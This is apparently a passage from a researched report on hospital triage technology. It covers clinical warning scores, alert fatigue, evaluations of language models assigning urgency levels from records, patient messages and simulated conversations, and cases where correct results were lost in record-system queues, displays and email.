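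The trial randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals to use CONCERN or continue with usual care, and included 60,893 patients between October 2020 and October 2022. The researchers reported a 35.6% lower risk of death, an 11.2% shorter stay and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. NEJM Journal Watch gives mortality as 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Casey quotes a developer as saying that 12% more people left hospital alive. This cannot be literally true, because about 99% of both groups survived. The figure probably refers to how quickly patients went home.

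Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. This may be how the system helped, if doctors moved patients before they collapsed, though in many studies such a rise would count as a bad outcome.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the results for TREWS or COMPOSER. Both groups of units worked through the same seasons and the same pandemic, and the results included slow responders as well as quick ones. But staff knew which units had the scores, and differences between units matter more when there are only 74. Mortality was low partly because of who took part. According to Rossetti (2026), in *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI*, patients had to stay more than 24 hours, and the trial excluded those with orders not to resuscitate. The results are therefore weak evidence about patients in an emergency waiting room. Rossetti, who led the research, is a named inventor on a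 patent application for the technology.

A weakness of CONCERN is that it depends on nurses having time to act on their worries. On an understaffed night, a worried nurse may have no time for extra checks, and the patient's score could stay green.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when staff respond less to alerts after receiving many false or unhelpful ones. Response rates vary widely between systems. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Staff at the TREWS hospitals evaluated 89% of that system's alerts. In San Diego, nurses closed only about 6% of COMPOSER's alerts without answering, and that share did not rise over the five months.

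The number of alerts probably explains part of this, as COMPOSER produced only 1.65 per nurse per month. But hospitals count responses differently, and a nurse can click a button without examining the patient. Low response rates can reflect awkward software or too little time as much as distrust.

A manageable number of alerts can become excessive when the mix of patients changes. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert each day had risen from 9% to 21%. Total alerts had risen 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Many of the alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker. Nurses at a Michigan hospital still reported too many alerts,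 and the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

The usual remedy is to mute a patient's alerts for several hours after the first one. This reduces interruptions, but if a patient triggers a false alarm on arrival and starts to develop sepsis six hours later, an eight-hour mute will suppress the warning. Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting, judging each score on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Without muting, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. The method may be a little harsh, because it counts an alert ten hours before sepsis as false even if it made staff more watchful.

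Hospital policy can add to the burden of false alerts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. If so, those alerts are far more accurate than Epic's. But the policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser responded that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

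### The BioButton pilot

Alerts can also fail because nurses cannot tell what they mean. In 2023, the bone marrow transplant unit at UC Davis Health in California introduced the BioButton, a small sensor that sticks to the patient's chest and continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing.

Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that the alerts were "vague", flagging a change in vital signs without showing what had changed. She often followed them up and found nothing. Managers had told nurses that the device could help detect bleeding in the brain, a particular danger for these patients. Beebe pointed out that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient, none of which the sensor measures. Heart rate and breathing change only once the bleed is far advanced.

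Beebe is also a union representative who had raised concerns before the launch, and the hospital has not published figures on how many alerts were correct. But the hospital agrees with her on the main point. After about a year, UC Davis decided not to adopt the BioButton because its alerts offered no clear advantage over the monitors already in use. Beebe attributed this to nurses noticing the sickest patients much faster than the device did.

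## Language models that judge urgency

The BioButton had no way to detect slurred speech, but a language model can use any sign that somebody puts into words, even one its designers didn't anticipate. It doesn't need a matching question or coded field to use "His lips have gone a bit blue" or "I had brain surgery last week". The model may still give the sign too little weight. In tests, performance has ranged from better than doctors to barely better than chance, and much of that variation comes from what the researchers gave the model to read.

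The tools differ in who sees the output. Some advise patients directly. The best known is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and says is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Within weeks, OpenAI reported about 40 million users a day, according to Mount Sinai's news release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Other tools advise staff by reading a triage note or transcript and suggesting a level. Voice agents answer nurse lines and help decide which calls go straight to a nurse. A nurse can reject a bad suggestion about a patient at the desk, but can't correct advice sent directly to a patient at home or assess a caller who was never put through.

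### From free text to an urgency level

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far, and the software picks one. To get a triage level, a developer gives the model instructions along with the patient's details. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote out the ESI rules, added a patient's record or conversation, and asked for a single number from 1 to 5. They took the number with the highest probability as the triage level.

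Suppose the model gives "2" a probability of 45%, "3" 40%, and the other levels 15% combined, so it answers 2. Unless someone has checked the 45% against a large number of cases, it may not be a reliable estimate of the chance that level 2 is correct. It also doesn't measure the patient's risk of needing intensive care. A hospital can make TriageGO more cautious by lowering a threshold, but doing the same with a language model usually means rewording the instructions and testing everything again.

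| | Question protocol | Calibrated risk score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Answers to set questions | Coded data, such as age and vital signs | Any text |
| Basis for the level | The first answer that leads to a disposition | Estimated probability of a defined outcome | The most probable next words |
| Way to make it more cautious | Change a question or its disposition | Lower the threshold | Reword the instructions or retrain the model |
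| Same input twice | Same result | Same result | Result may differ |

The last row matters because many systems choose partly at random among the probable tokens. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in two patient-facing tools at Duke University, a language model with written instructions and a version with an added set of rules. The team ran 40 cases through each tool 20 times. The model with instructions alone gave a case its most common ESI level in 85% of runs on average, and a different level in about three of the 20. The version with rules gave each case the same level every time.

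### Results on complete records

The most favourable comparison with doctors comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). A model from OpenAI's o1 series and two experienced physicians worked from the same text records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. Using only the information available at triage, the model named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 67% of patients, while the physicians did so for 55% and 50%.

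The result is more convincing than a high score on exam questions because it came from real patients with untidy notes. But the task was to name the illness, which triage doesn't require. A nurse can correctly put a patient with chest pain in level 2 without knowing whether the cause is the heart or the aorta. The physicians could also only read the notes, without the advantage of seeing the patient.

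Other tests on records measured how well models judge urgency. Srirag and colleagues cite Williams and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 could distinguish more urgent from less urgent patients about as well as a physician. Srirag and colleagues also cite a study in which models overtriaged about as much as untrained doctors did.

Heerschap and colleagues ran their two tools on 10,030 emergency records and compared the results with the ESI levels in those records.

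| | Instructions only | With added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ESI level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Undertriage, all patients | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Overtriage, all patients | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Undertriage, level 1 patients | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Undertriage, acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |

The 57.5% measures the model's agreement with the level that hospital staff had assigned, so some of the "errors" will be cases in which the model was right. The figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 59% that the Emergency Nurses Association gives for nurses, although the two are close.

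Both tools undertriaged many level 1 patients, but the consequences would differ. The model with instructions alone put about 65% of these patients in level 2, where staff would still see them quickly, and only 1.9% in level 3 or below. The version with rules put 45.1% in level 3 or below, where a patient can wait for hours.

Adding rules to the language model more than doubled undertriage, although it also made the output shorter, more repeatable and more readable according to an automated measure. A developer who looked only at those three qualities would have chosen the more dangerous version. Clinicians who rated the outputs for 40 cases preferred the version without the rules on every measure.

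### Sixty scripted patients

Professionals write the records, so testing a model on them reveals little about how it handles a message from a patient. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York therefore tested ChatGPT Health on messages written in the first person (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They ran the test from 9 to 11 January 2026, within days of the product's launch, and logged the underlying model as GPT-5-mini in its thinking mode.

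Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians agreed on the correct advice for each of the 60 vignettes. The researchers then varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether the message included a remark playing down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care such as a lack of transport. Testing each vignette with all 16 combinations of these details produced 960 responses.

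Half of the vignettes had a single correct answer. The results for those were as follows.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Undertriaged | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

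The 52% in the bottom row, which became the headline, represents 33 of 64 responses, all about two illnesses. ChatGPT Health undertriaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those responses. Counting all six illnesses together lowers undertriage to 17%. Both figures depend on which illnesses the researchers picked, so neither is a rate for emergencies in general.

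The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. One version of the vignette included a raised carbon dioxide level, which together with the other results pointed to impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and was not straining to breathe, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Test results did not improve triage for ketoacidosis either. The tool undertriaged the patient in five of 16 responses when the vignette included test results and in none of 16 when it did not. In some of those five, it called normal potassium or creatinine reassuring.

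#### When someone plays down the symptoms

The remarks playing down symptoms mainly affected borderline cases, where the physicians had accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% of those without, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide margin of error (3.7 to 36.6). It is larger than the fourfold rise in the percentages because it compares responses to the same case, and some cases shifted much more readily than others.

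Most of these shifts stayed within the range that the physicians had accepted, despite the odds ratio of 11.7. Only about three of the 480 borderline responses were less urgent than that range allowed. In the clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or immediately, undertriage was 13.4% with the remark and 17.9% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, the result shows that a relative's opinion can change the advice when the facts have not changed. With a less carefully balanced set of cases, the same effect could make the advice less urgent than is safe.

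#### Race, gender and suicide warnings

A counterfactual test changes one personal detail and keeps everything else the same, so any change in the advice must come from that detail or from random variation between runs. In the clear urgent cases, ChatGPT Health undertriaged Black patients in 17.0% of responses and White patients in 14.3%. The rates for women and men were also 17.0% and 14.3%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study could easily have missed a real one, since its margin of error ran from half the odds of undertriage to more than seven times the odds. Srirag and colleagues cite an earlier counterfactual study, by Omar and colleagues (2025), in which models rated patients from marginalised groups as more urgent than other patients with identical symptoms.

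The researchers also checked whether a banner with crisis helpline details appeared when a message mentioned suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For one patient who had identified a method of suicide, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms, and never when the message also contained normal test results. The published counts fit "erratic" better than "inverted relative to clinical risk", which is how the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, described the alerts in Mount Sinai's release. The banner appeared in 17% of responses where the patient had identified a method, 24% where the patient had active suicidal thoughts but no method, and 6% where the thoughts were passive, all of which are far too low for a safeguard.

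### Criticism, OpenAI's reply and a retest

According to Pulse Today, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. The published peer review file shows that reviewers had also questioned the test's realism. One objected that real users write long, disorganised messages, and another objected that the test forced the tool to choose a letter from A to D. The second reviewer added that the figure of 960 responses made the test look larger than it was, because most of the 16 variations hardly changed the advice.

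Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that tidy vignettes were best-case conditions, so the tool would probably do no better with incomplete messages from the public. This is plausible, but a real user can answer questions, and the test instructions required the tool to choose an urgency level even if it would normally have asked for more information.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney tested how much the format mattered. They gave the 60 vignettes to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. With the original prompts, the models gave acceptable advice 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same 60 messages.

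The researchers then rewrote the messages in a patient's style, keeping the facts the same, and let the models answer either in their own words or with a letter. For each of the four emergency patients, the table gives the number of responses that advised going to the emergency department immediately.

| | Original prompt, letter | Original wording, free answer | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, letter |
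|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Undertriage, all four** | **16.7%** | **35.4%** | **50.0%** | **20.8%** |

Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges, converting all the free-text answers into urgency levels. The counts come from GPT-5.4's ratings and the percentages from both judges' ratings. The two sets of ratings sometimes differed widely. Of the six ketoacidosis answers to the version with the original wording and symptoms only, GPT-5.4 counted one as sending the patient to the emergency department, and Claude Opus 4.6 counted five.

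The answers explain the confusion. A typical answer was that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Under the scoring rules, the main recommendation was "be seen today", which counted as undertriage. A physician who reviewed two of the disputed emergency answers rated both as safe. Of all the free answers, 60% made the next step depend on information the model did not yet have.

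So part of the undertriage in free answers came from reducing a conditional plan to one of four letters. But free answers can also be more accurate than letter choices. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 went from four correct runs to 25, while both Claude models were right every time in both formats. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation "rescues" the models, but the researchers withdrew that claim after the second experiment.

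In the retest, all six models usually failed to send the patient with asthma symptoms to the emergency department, whatever the format. The reviewing physician doubted that the patient needed to go there immediately, so the dispute is partly about the correct answer. The models also generated a new response for each format, so the experiment cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it.

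Rewording the instructions also improved results. When the researchers told the models to consider how serious a condition might be separately from how soon someone should see the patient, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%, the best results in the study. These results came from a single run, but they suggest that developers can gain several percentage points without training a new model.

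### When the facts arrive one at a time

In all of these tests, someone had already gathered the facts. A record might read "58-year-old man, chest pain for two hours, sweating, heart rate 110". At the triage desk, the same man may start by saying "I think I pulled something at the gym", mention the sweating only when the nurse asks, and have his pulse taken a minute later. The nurse has to revise a first impression as each new fact comes in.

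Srirag and colleagues tested whether language models can judge urgency from a triage conversation. Real triage conversations are private, so the researchers used a language model to turn 425 emergency records into conversations between a nurse and a patient. They stopped each conversation at five points and asked six models for an ESI level each time. The first stop came after four turns, which covered the patient's main complaint.

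They measured agreement with the level in the record using quadratic weighted kappa. This compares the gaps between two sets of ratings with the gaps that chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the ratings ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

A quadratic weighted kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The measure squares the gap between two ratings, so confusing level 1 with level 5 counts 16 times as much as confusing level 1 with level 2. If patients were spread evenly across the five levels, a rater who was always one level out would score about 0.75. A rater who put everyone in level 3 would score 0, despite never being more than two levels out. Kappa doesn't distinguish undertriage from overtriage.

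In one part of the study, the models could choose when to commit to a level. Three emergency clinicians did the same task on the same 50 conversations.

| | Complete records (425) | Conversations, at the point of decision (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.215 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.195 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.295 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.016 |
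| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.280 |
| Three clinicians | – | 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943 |

The study's abstract gives the clinicians' range as 0.887 to 0.929. The best model scored 0.295, so its squared errors were about 70% of what chance would produce. Most models committed a quarter or half of the way through the rest of the conversation, while the clinicians tended to wait longer.

Waiting would not have helped the models much, because when they had to answer at every stage, their agreement levelled off after the first four turns and sometimes fell later. To find out why, the researchers removed or moved parts of the conversations. Deleting later turns made almost no difference. Deleting the main complaint lowered agreement at every later stage, and putting it back at the end restored agreement to its original level. The models therefore seem to have anchored on the content of the complaint, wherever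 it appeared.

The models did respond to information beyond the complaint. Claude and GPT picked out more warning signs in level 1 conversations than in level 5 ones, even with the complaint removed. As the four open models read on, the probability they gave to the correct level fell, on average, to between a half and a sixth of its starting value by the end.

Most answers were level 2 or 3, and every model undertriaged level 1 patients at every stage. Taking a vote among several models did not solve the problem, because they agreed with one another more than with the correct level. Longer reasoning slightly improved one of the two smallest models, and none of the other methods the researchers tried helped the larger ones.

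The clinicians' scores are suspiciously high compared with real triage, where nurses often disagree about the level. The software built each conversation from a case with a known level, and may have made the clues clearer than a real patient would. That would make the test easier for people, but it does not explain why the models did so badly. The researchers also tested the models on 50 conversations written by two emergency clinicians and found the same plateau. The test used an artificially even spread of levels, so the exact scores would not apply in a department where most patients are level 3.

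A staff tool that reads the nurse's finished note may agree reasonably well with the recorded level, but by then the nurse has done most of the triage. A model that listens to the conversation and suggests a level early could save more time, but the models failed at this task.

### When members of the public ask for advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models with real people, who have to decide what to type, rather than simulated patients, who answer every question the simulated nurse asks. They gave 1,298 adults written medical scenarios and asked them what they thought was wrong and where they would seek care. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

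When tested alone on the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. On both measures, they did no better than people without a model.

*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California San Francisco, attributes the drop to both the users and the models. Users left out important details or misread the replies. The models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or gave different advice for similar symptoms.

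Random assignment makes this strong evidence that access to these models did not improve people's decisions. But the participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better, or describe it worse out of fear. The models were also much older than those in the Sydney retest, where 37% of free answers included at least one direct question to the patient. Asking more questions should help draw out missing details.

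They might not help with misreading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues defend conditional advice, such as going to hospital if a ketone reading is high, as a sensible first reply. Such advice works only if the patient understands when it applies, takes the reading and acts on it. The researchers call for a test with patient answers written in advance, so that the model can ask questions before giving advice. That would be a fairer test of the models, but it would not show whether real patients misread the advice, for example by skimming a reply and stopping at "be seen today".

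### A voice agent on a cancer nurse line

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent for its nurse triage line to all eight of its locations after a pilot, according to Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. During the pilot, the proportion of calls that went straight to a triage nurse fell from 75% to 26%, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, which also reports a projected saving of 7,200 hours of staff time a year.

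The agent, Ellipsis Health's Sage, collects information from callers and filters out requests that don't need a nurse, such as those about appointments. This is a narrower task than assigning an acuity level, but a patient with a serious side effect may reach a nurse sooner if the nurses are not busy with scheduling.

A voice agent that sorts calls into "clinical" and "administrative" is making a triage decision. Someone on chemotherapy might call to move an appointment because they have felt shivery since last night. If the agent treats the call as a scheduling request, it may misroute it, even though fever during chemotherapy is an ESI level 2 emergency. The Sydney and New South Wales studies did not test voice agents, but a model that gives too much weight to the caller's opening request would be prone to this mistake.

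The reported results concern workload. Yesil gives no figures for missed emergencies, delays or harm, and warns that fewer calls to nurses do not in themselves mean safer decisions. Out of every 1,000 calls, about 490 that would once have gone directly to a nurse now go somewhere else first. If 1% of those callers had a symptom that needed urgent attention, that would be about five patients per 1,000 calls. The 26% figure would be the same whether the agent missed all five or passed them on promptly.

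Ellipsis Health has announced a partnership with Clearstep, a maker of triage software, that allows its agent, Sage, to assess symptoms during a call. A hospital that adopted this would rely on the agent to judge how ill the caller is as well as what the call is about. Workload figures from a pilot of call routing would be weak evidence of how well the agent judges illness.

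## Correct results lost in queues, screens and handovers

On 31 August 2024, Chloe Ellis filled in the NHS 111 online assessment. She reported chest pain, back pain and breathlessness, and said she took a contraceptive pill, which can raise the risk of blood clots. The assessment identified a suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, and advised her to go to an emergency department.

She went to Dewsbury District Hospital in West Yorkshire the same day. The assessment had not told her about the suspected clot, and the hospital staff could not see its result. Nobody asked what medicines she took. Staff diagnosed a viral illness and sent her home, and she died three days later. In *Chloe Ellis*, the coroner, Longstaff (2025), concluded that she would probably have survived if the hospital had learned about the pill, because staff would then have given her blood thinners and ordered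 tests that would have found the clot.

At the time, no emergency department in West Yorkshire could see 111 online assessments, according to the area's NHS planning body, West Yorkshire Integrated Care Board (2025). The inquest had heard that the board could choose to pay for this access. The board replied that NHS England commissions 111 online nationally, and said it would wait for a new national standard for passing such information between systems. The software at Dewsbury did not yet work with that standard. The board thought emergency departments could have the data by March 2026.

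A cheaper fix would be to tell patients which condition the assessment has flagged, so that they can tell the triage nurse. This would frighten some people unnecessarily, because a questionnaire with a low threshold flags many patients who do not have a clot. But Ellis was already on her way to hospital, and if she had mentioned a possible clot, the nurse might have asked about her medicines.

After someone enters a request or a result, it has to pass through several more steps before it helps the patient. Each step in the table has a documented failure.

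| Step | What went wrong | Software involved |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | A US hospital's orders went to a queue that staff could not see | Patient record system |
| Joining a worklist | A missed appointment never reached the schedulers' queue | Patient record system |
| Display | A maternity unit's screens showed deterioration scores incorrectly | Warning score within a patient record system |
| Noticing | A patient's message about breathing difficulty waited three days | Ordinary email |
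| Acting | A hospital treated an urgent referral as routine | Referral and booking process |
| Closing | Staff filed a very abnormal blood result by mistake | Laboratory reporting to a GP |

Most of these failures happened in the record systems, email and referral processes that triage depends on, and did not involve triage software. The same faults could lose a triage recommendation or an alert.

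### Routing: the "unknown queue"

In October 2020, a medical centre in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to switch fully to a new record system from Cerner (later bought by Oracle). By the following June, the system had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders for tests, appointments and other care. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (VA OIG, 2022), a report by the department's inspector general, explains how.

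A clinician placing an order had to choose a location from a drop-down menu, which included locations that Cerner had not matched to that type of order in the software. If the clinician chose one of those, the system accepted the order and showed it as successful, but put it in the "unknown queue", so the clinic or laboratory never received it. Staff could not open the queue, and the inspectors found no evidence that Cerner had given the VA usable information about it before the launch. The VA's old system would have warned the clinician and refused to let them sign the order.

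Patients were the first to notice the problem, when they asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. A radiology technician reported it, and Cerner's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | The hospital starts using the system |
| 28 October 2020 | The radiology technician reports lost orders |
| June 2021 | Lost orders pass 11,000, and clinicians begin reviewing patients for harm |
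| September 2021 | Cerner removes unmatched locations from the menu |
| February 2022 | Cerner adds a warning for anyone who tries to order with an unmatched location |
| March 2022 | VA staff can list the orders in the queue themselves |
| 23 June 2022 | Inspectors find 522 orders in the queue |

Until March 2022, a Cerner employee had to send the hospital a daily list, and staff cancelled and re-entered each order by hand. The 522 orders surprised the programme's director, who told the inspectors that same day that the work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. According to Nextgov's 2024 news report *Issues with VA’s new EHR have contributed to patient harms*, the department has since addressed the problem.

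Nextgov also reports direct harm to at least 149 veterans, but the inspectors counted 149 adverse events, of which 2 were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. "Minor" meant no injury and no extra care, so about a third of the events led to more treatment or lasting harm. Some minor events were still serious delays, such as a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waiting 14 months for an appointment about treatment. In one of the major cases, the system lost an order for psychiatric follow-up for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, who later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and needed admission to hospital.

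The department's deputy secretary disputed the report, arguing that the count should exclude radiology orders, which made up 77% of the total, and that orders mostly go unfilled because of human error. The first argument is partly reasonable, since radiology staff with the right access could find those orders elsewhere in the system. Excluding them leaves about 2,500 orders. The second argument is weak because a clinician who picks an option from the menu and sees the order go through has no reason to check whether it arrived.

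### Worklists that leave patients out

A worklist is the on-screen queue of patients, requests or alerts awaiting action. Staff tend to treat it as a complete list of the people who need something, but nothing on the screen looks wrong if a patient was never added.

VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) describes such a case in Columbus, Ohio, in 2022. The hospital used the same Cerner system, but the fault was different. A patient who had previously attempted suicide and misused inhalants missed a mental health appointment. A psychologist and an assistant each phoned that day, and the assistant sent a letter. The department's policy required three calls on separate days as well as a letter. Marking the patient as a "no-show" should have added the missed appointment to a queue that prompted schedulers to keep trying. It never reached the queue, so nobody made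 the remaining calls. The patient died of an accidental inhalant overdose 42 days after the missed appointment.

The inspectors concluded that the lack of contact after the queue fault may have contributed to the death. More calls might not have worked, because staff had tried repeatedly to reach the same patient in 2021 without success. The inspectors also found that the psychologist had not thoroughly assessed the patient's severe depression. In the year before, the hospital had failed to send the supportive monthly letters it was supposed to send to patients recently considered at high risk of suicide.

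Staff reported the fault eight days after the patient died, and the supplier took another ten weeks to resolve it. By then, the department had also reduced the number of times hospitals with the new system had to try to contact patients who missed appointments. It did so from May 2022 because the software could not easily track attempts for each appointment. The official in charge said the change was meant to "make this workable", but the inspectors objected that how hard a hospital tried to reach a patient now depended on its record system.

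Patients can also disappear from a worklist after joining it. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, heard concerns that this happens in the NHS's electronic referral service. Its *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026) examines the risk to patients who "drop off" the service's worklists.

A safer worklist would keep each item until someone records what they did about it, and return to the sender anything it cannot deliver. Hospitals can also compare how many items were sent with how many arrived. If clinicians sign 500 orders in a day and the receiving departments get 480, then 20 are missing, even though every worklist looks normal. Comparing no-shows with rescheduling requests in the same way could have exposed the fault in Columbus.

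Managers responsible for a service sometimes do not know about queues that staff are answering. VA OIG's *Review of Clinical Contact Centers to Assess Leadership and Oversight* (2025) found 157 local phone queues at 24 medical facilities, which should have sent those calls to regional contact centres. Most of the centres' directors did not know that the queues existed. The staff answering them also had other duties, such as checking patients in. In the 2024 financial year, they failed to answer about 222,000 of 2.3 million calls. This was roughly 10%, twice the department's limit.

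These were mostly calls about appointments. The department's clinical triage lines left fewer calls unanswered, just under 5%. But a person who calls to book an appointment may also have an urgent symptom, as with the callers to Duke's cancer line, and a caller who hangs up leaves no description of it.

### Scores that display incorrectly

A result can mislead staff even when it reaches the right screen. HSJ's *Maternity warning system hit by IT fault* reports that a new record system at St George's Hospital in London displayed women's early warning scores incorrectly. These scores turn vital signs into points, and a high total means staff should call for help. Pregnant patients need their own version because pregnancy changes which vital signs are normal.

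The hospital first documented the fault in March 2025 and classified it as high risk, according to Putney News' *St George’s Hospital has been getting pregnancy risk scores wrong*. Ten months later, the supplier, Oracle Health, which also provides the VA's system, was still working on a fix, and the hospital could not give a definite date for it. The hospital had not reported the fault to the Care Quality Commission, England's care regulator, and said that such reports were "not expected practice". The commission had already issued the maternity unit a warning notice for safety failures.

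This fault affects clinical decision support directly, unlike the lost orders. A displayed score that is too low makes a patient who is getting worse look stable, while one that is too high gives staff false alarms and may lead them to stop trusting the scores. Telling staff about the fault helps only if they have time to work out each score themselves.

A score can also mislead when the software calculates it correctly from too little information. *Safety spotlight incomplete observations generating incorrect EWS*, from England's maternity safety investigators (MNSI), describes record systems that produced a score from only some of the vital signs. Staff could not always tell that anything was missing, and in some cases they were slow to call for help.

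The example below shows how large the difference can be. The patient is fictional and not pregnant, and the points come from NEWS2, the general early warning score for adults.

| Measurement | Value | Points with all measurements | Points with pulse and blood pressure only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 104 | 1 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 106 | 1 | 1 |
| Breathing rate | 26 | 3 | – |
| Oxygen saturation | 93%, breathing air | 2 | – |
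| Temperature | 38.5°C | 1 | – |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | – |
| **Total** | | **8** | **2** |

A total of 7 or more requires an emergency response, while a total of 2 means a nurse can repeat the measurements in a few hours. If the screen shows only "2" when measurements are missing, a doctor on another ward cannot tell whether the full total would be 2 or at least 7. Displaying "2, four measurements missing" would prevent the mistake. Withholding the score until all the measurements are entered would also prevent it, but could hide a useful warning when the few available measurements are already alarming.

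Faults can also affect the information behind a decision. Euroking, a maternity record system made by Magentus Software, could overwrite earlier information about a pregnancy with new entries. It could also copy details from one pregnancy into the record of the next, according to Patient Safety Learning's *National patient safety alert* (2023). A midwife might then see a complication, or the absence of one, from a different pregnancy. In *Identified safety risks with the Euroking maternity information system* (2023), NHS England told hospitals to check their systems as a precaution, although it had no evidence of harm at the time.

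### Messages that nobody reads in time

On 14 November 2023, Allan Hamilton emailed his GP practice in Greater Manchester to say he was having difficulty breathing and wanted advice. The practice replied on 17 November and asked whether he still needed an appointment. Two days later, someone found him unresponsive at home. He had died of pneumonia.

The coroner in *Allan Hamilton* (Mutch, 2024) concluded that Hamilton would probably not have died when he did if he had seen a doctor on 14 November. The case did not involve triage software. The practice encouraged patients to make contact electronically, but it had no system for tracking emails and no clear process for deciding which were urgent. A receptionist might have heard on the phone that Hamilton was breathless, but staff cannot tell an email about breathing from one about a repeat prescription until they open it.

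Professionals also assume that others will read their messages promptly. In January 2025, Broomwell HealthWatch, a telemedicine company, sent a surgery a report about a patient, Martin Ormond, and then corrected it. After Ormond died, Broomwell Health Watch (2026) told the coroner that it did not know exactly what had happened, but that its staff had probably assumed the surgery would read an email marked as amended while he was still there. They also expected an email to get through faster than a phone call, because surgeries often take a long time to answer. The coroner sent a formal warning to both the company and the surgery (Wilson, 2026, *Martin Ormond*).

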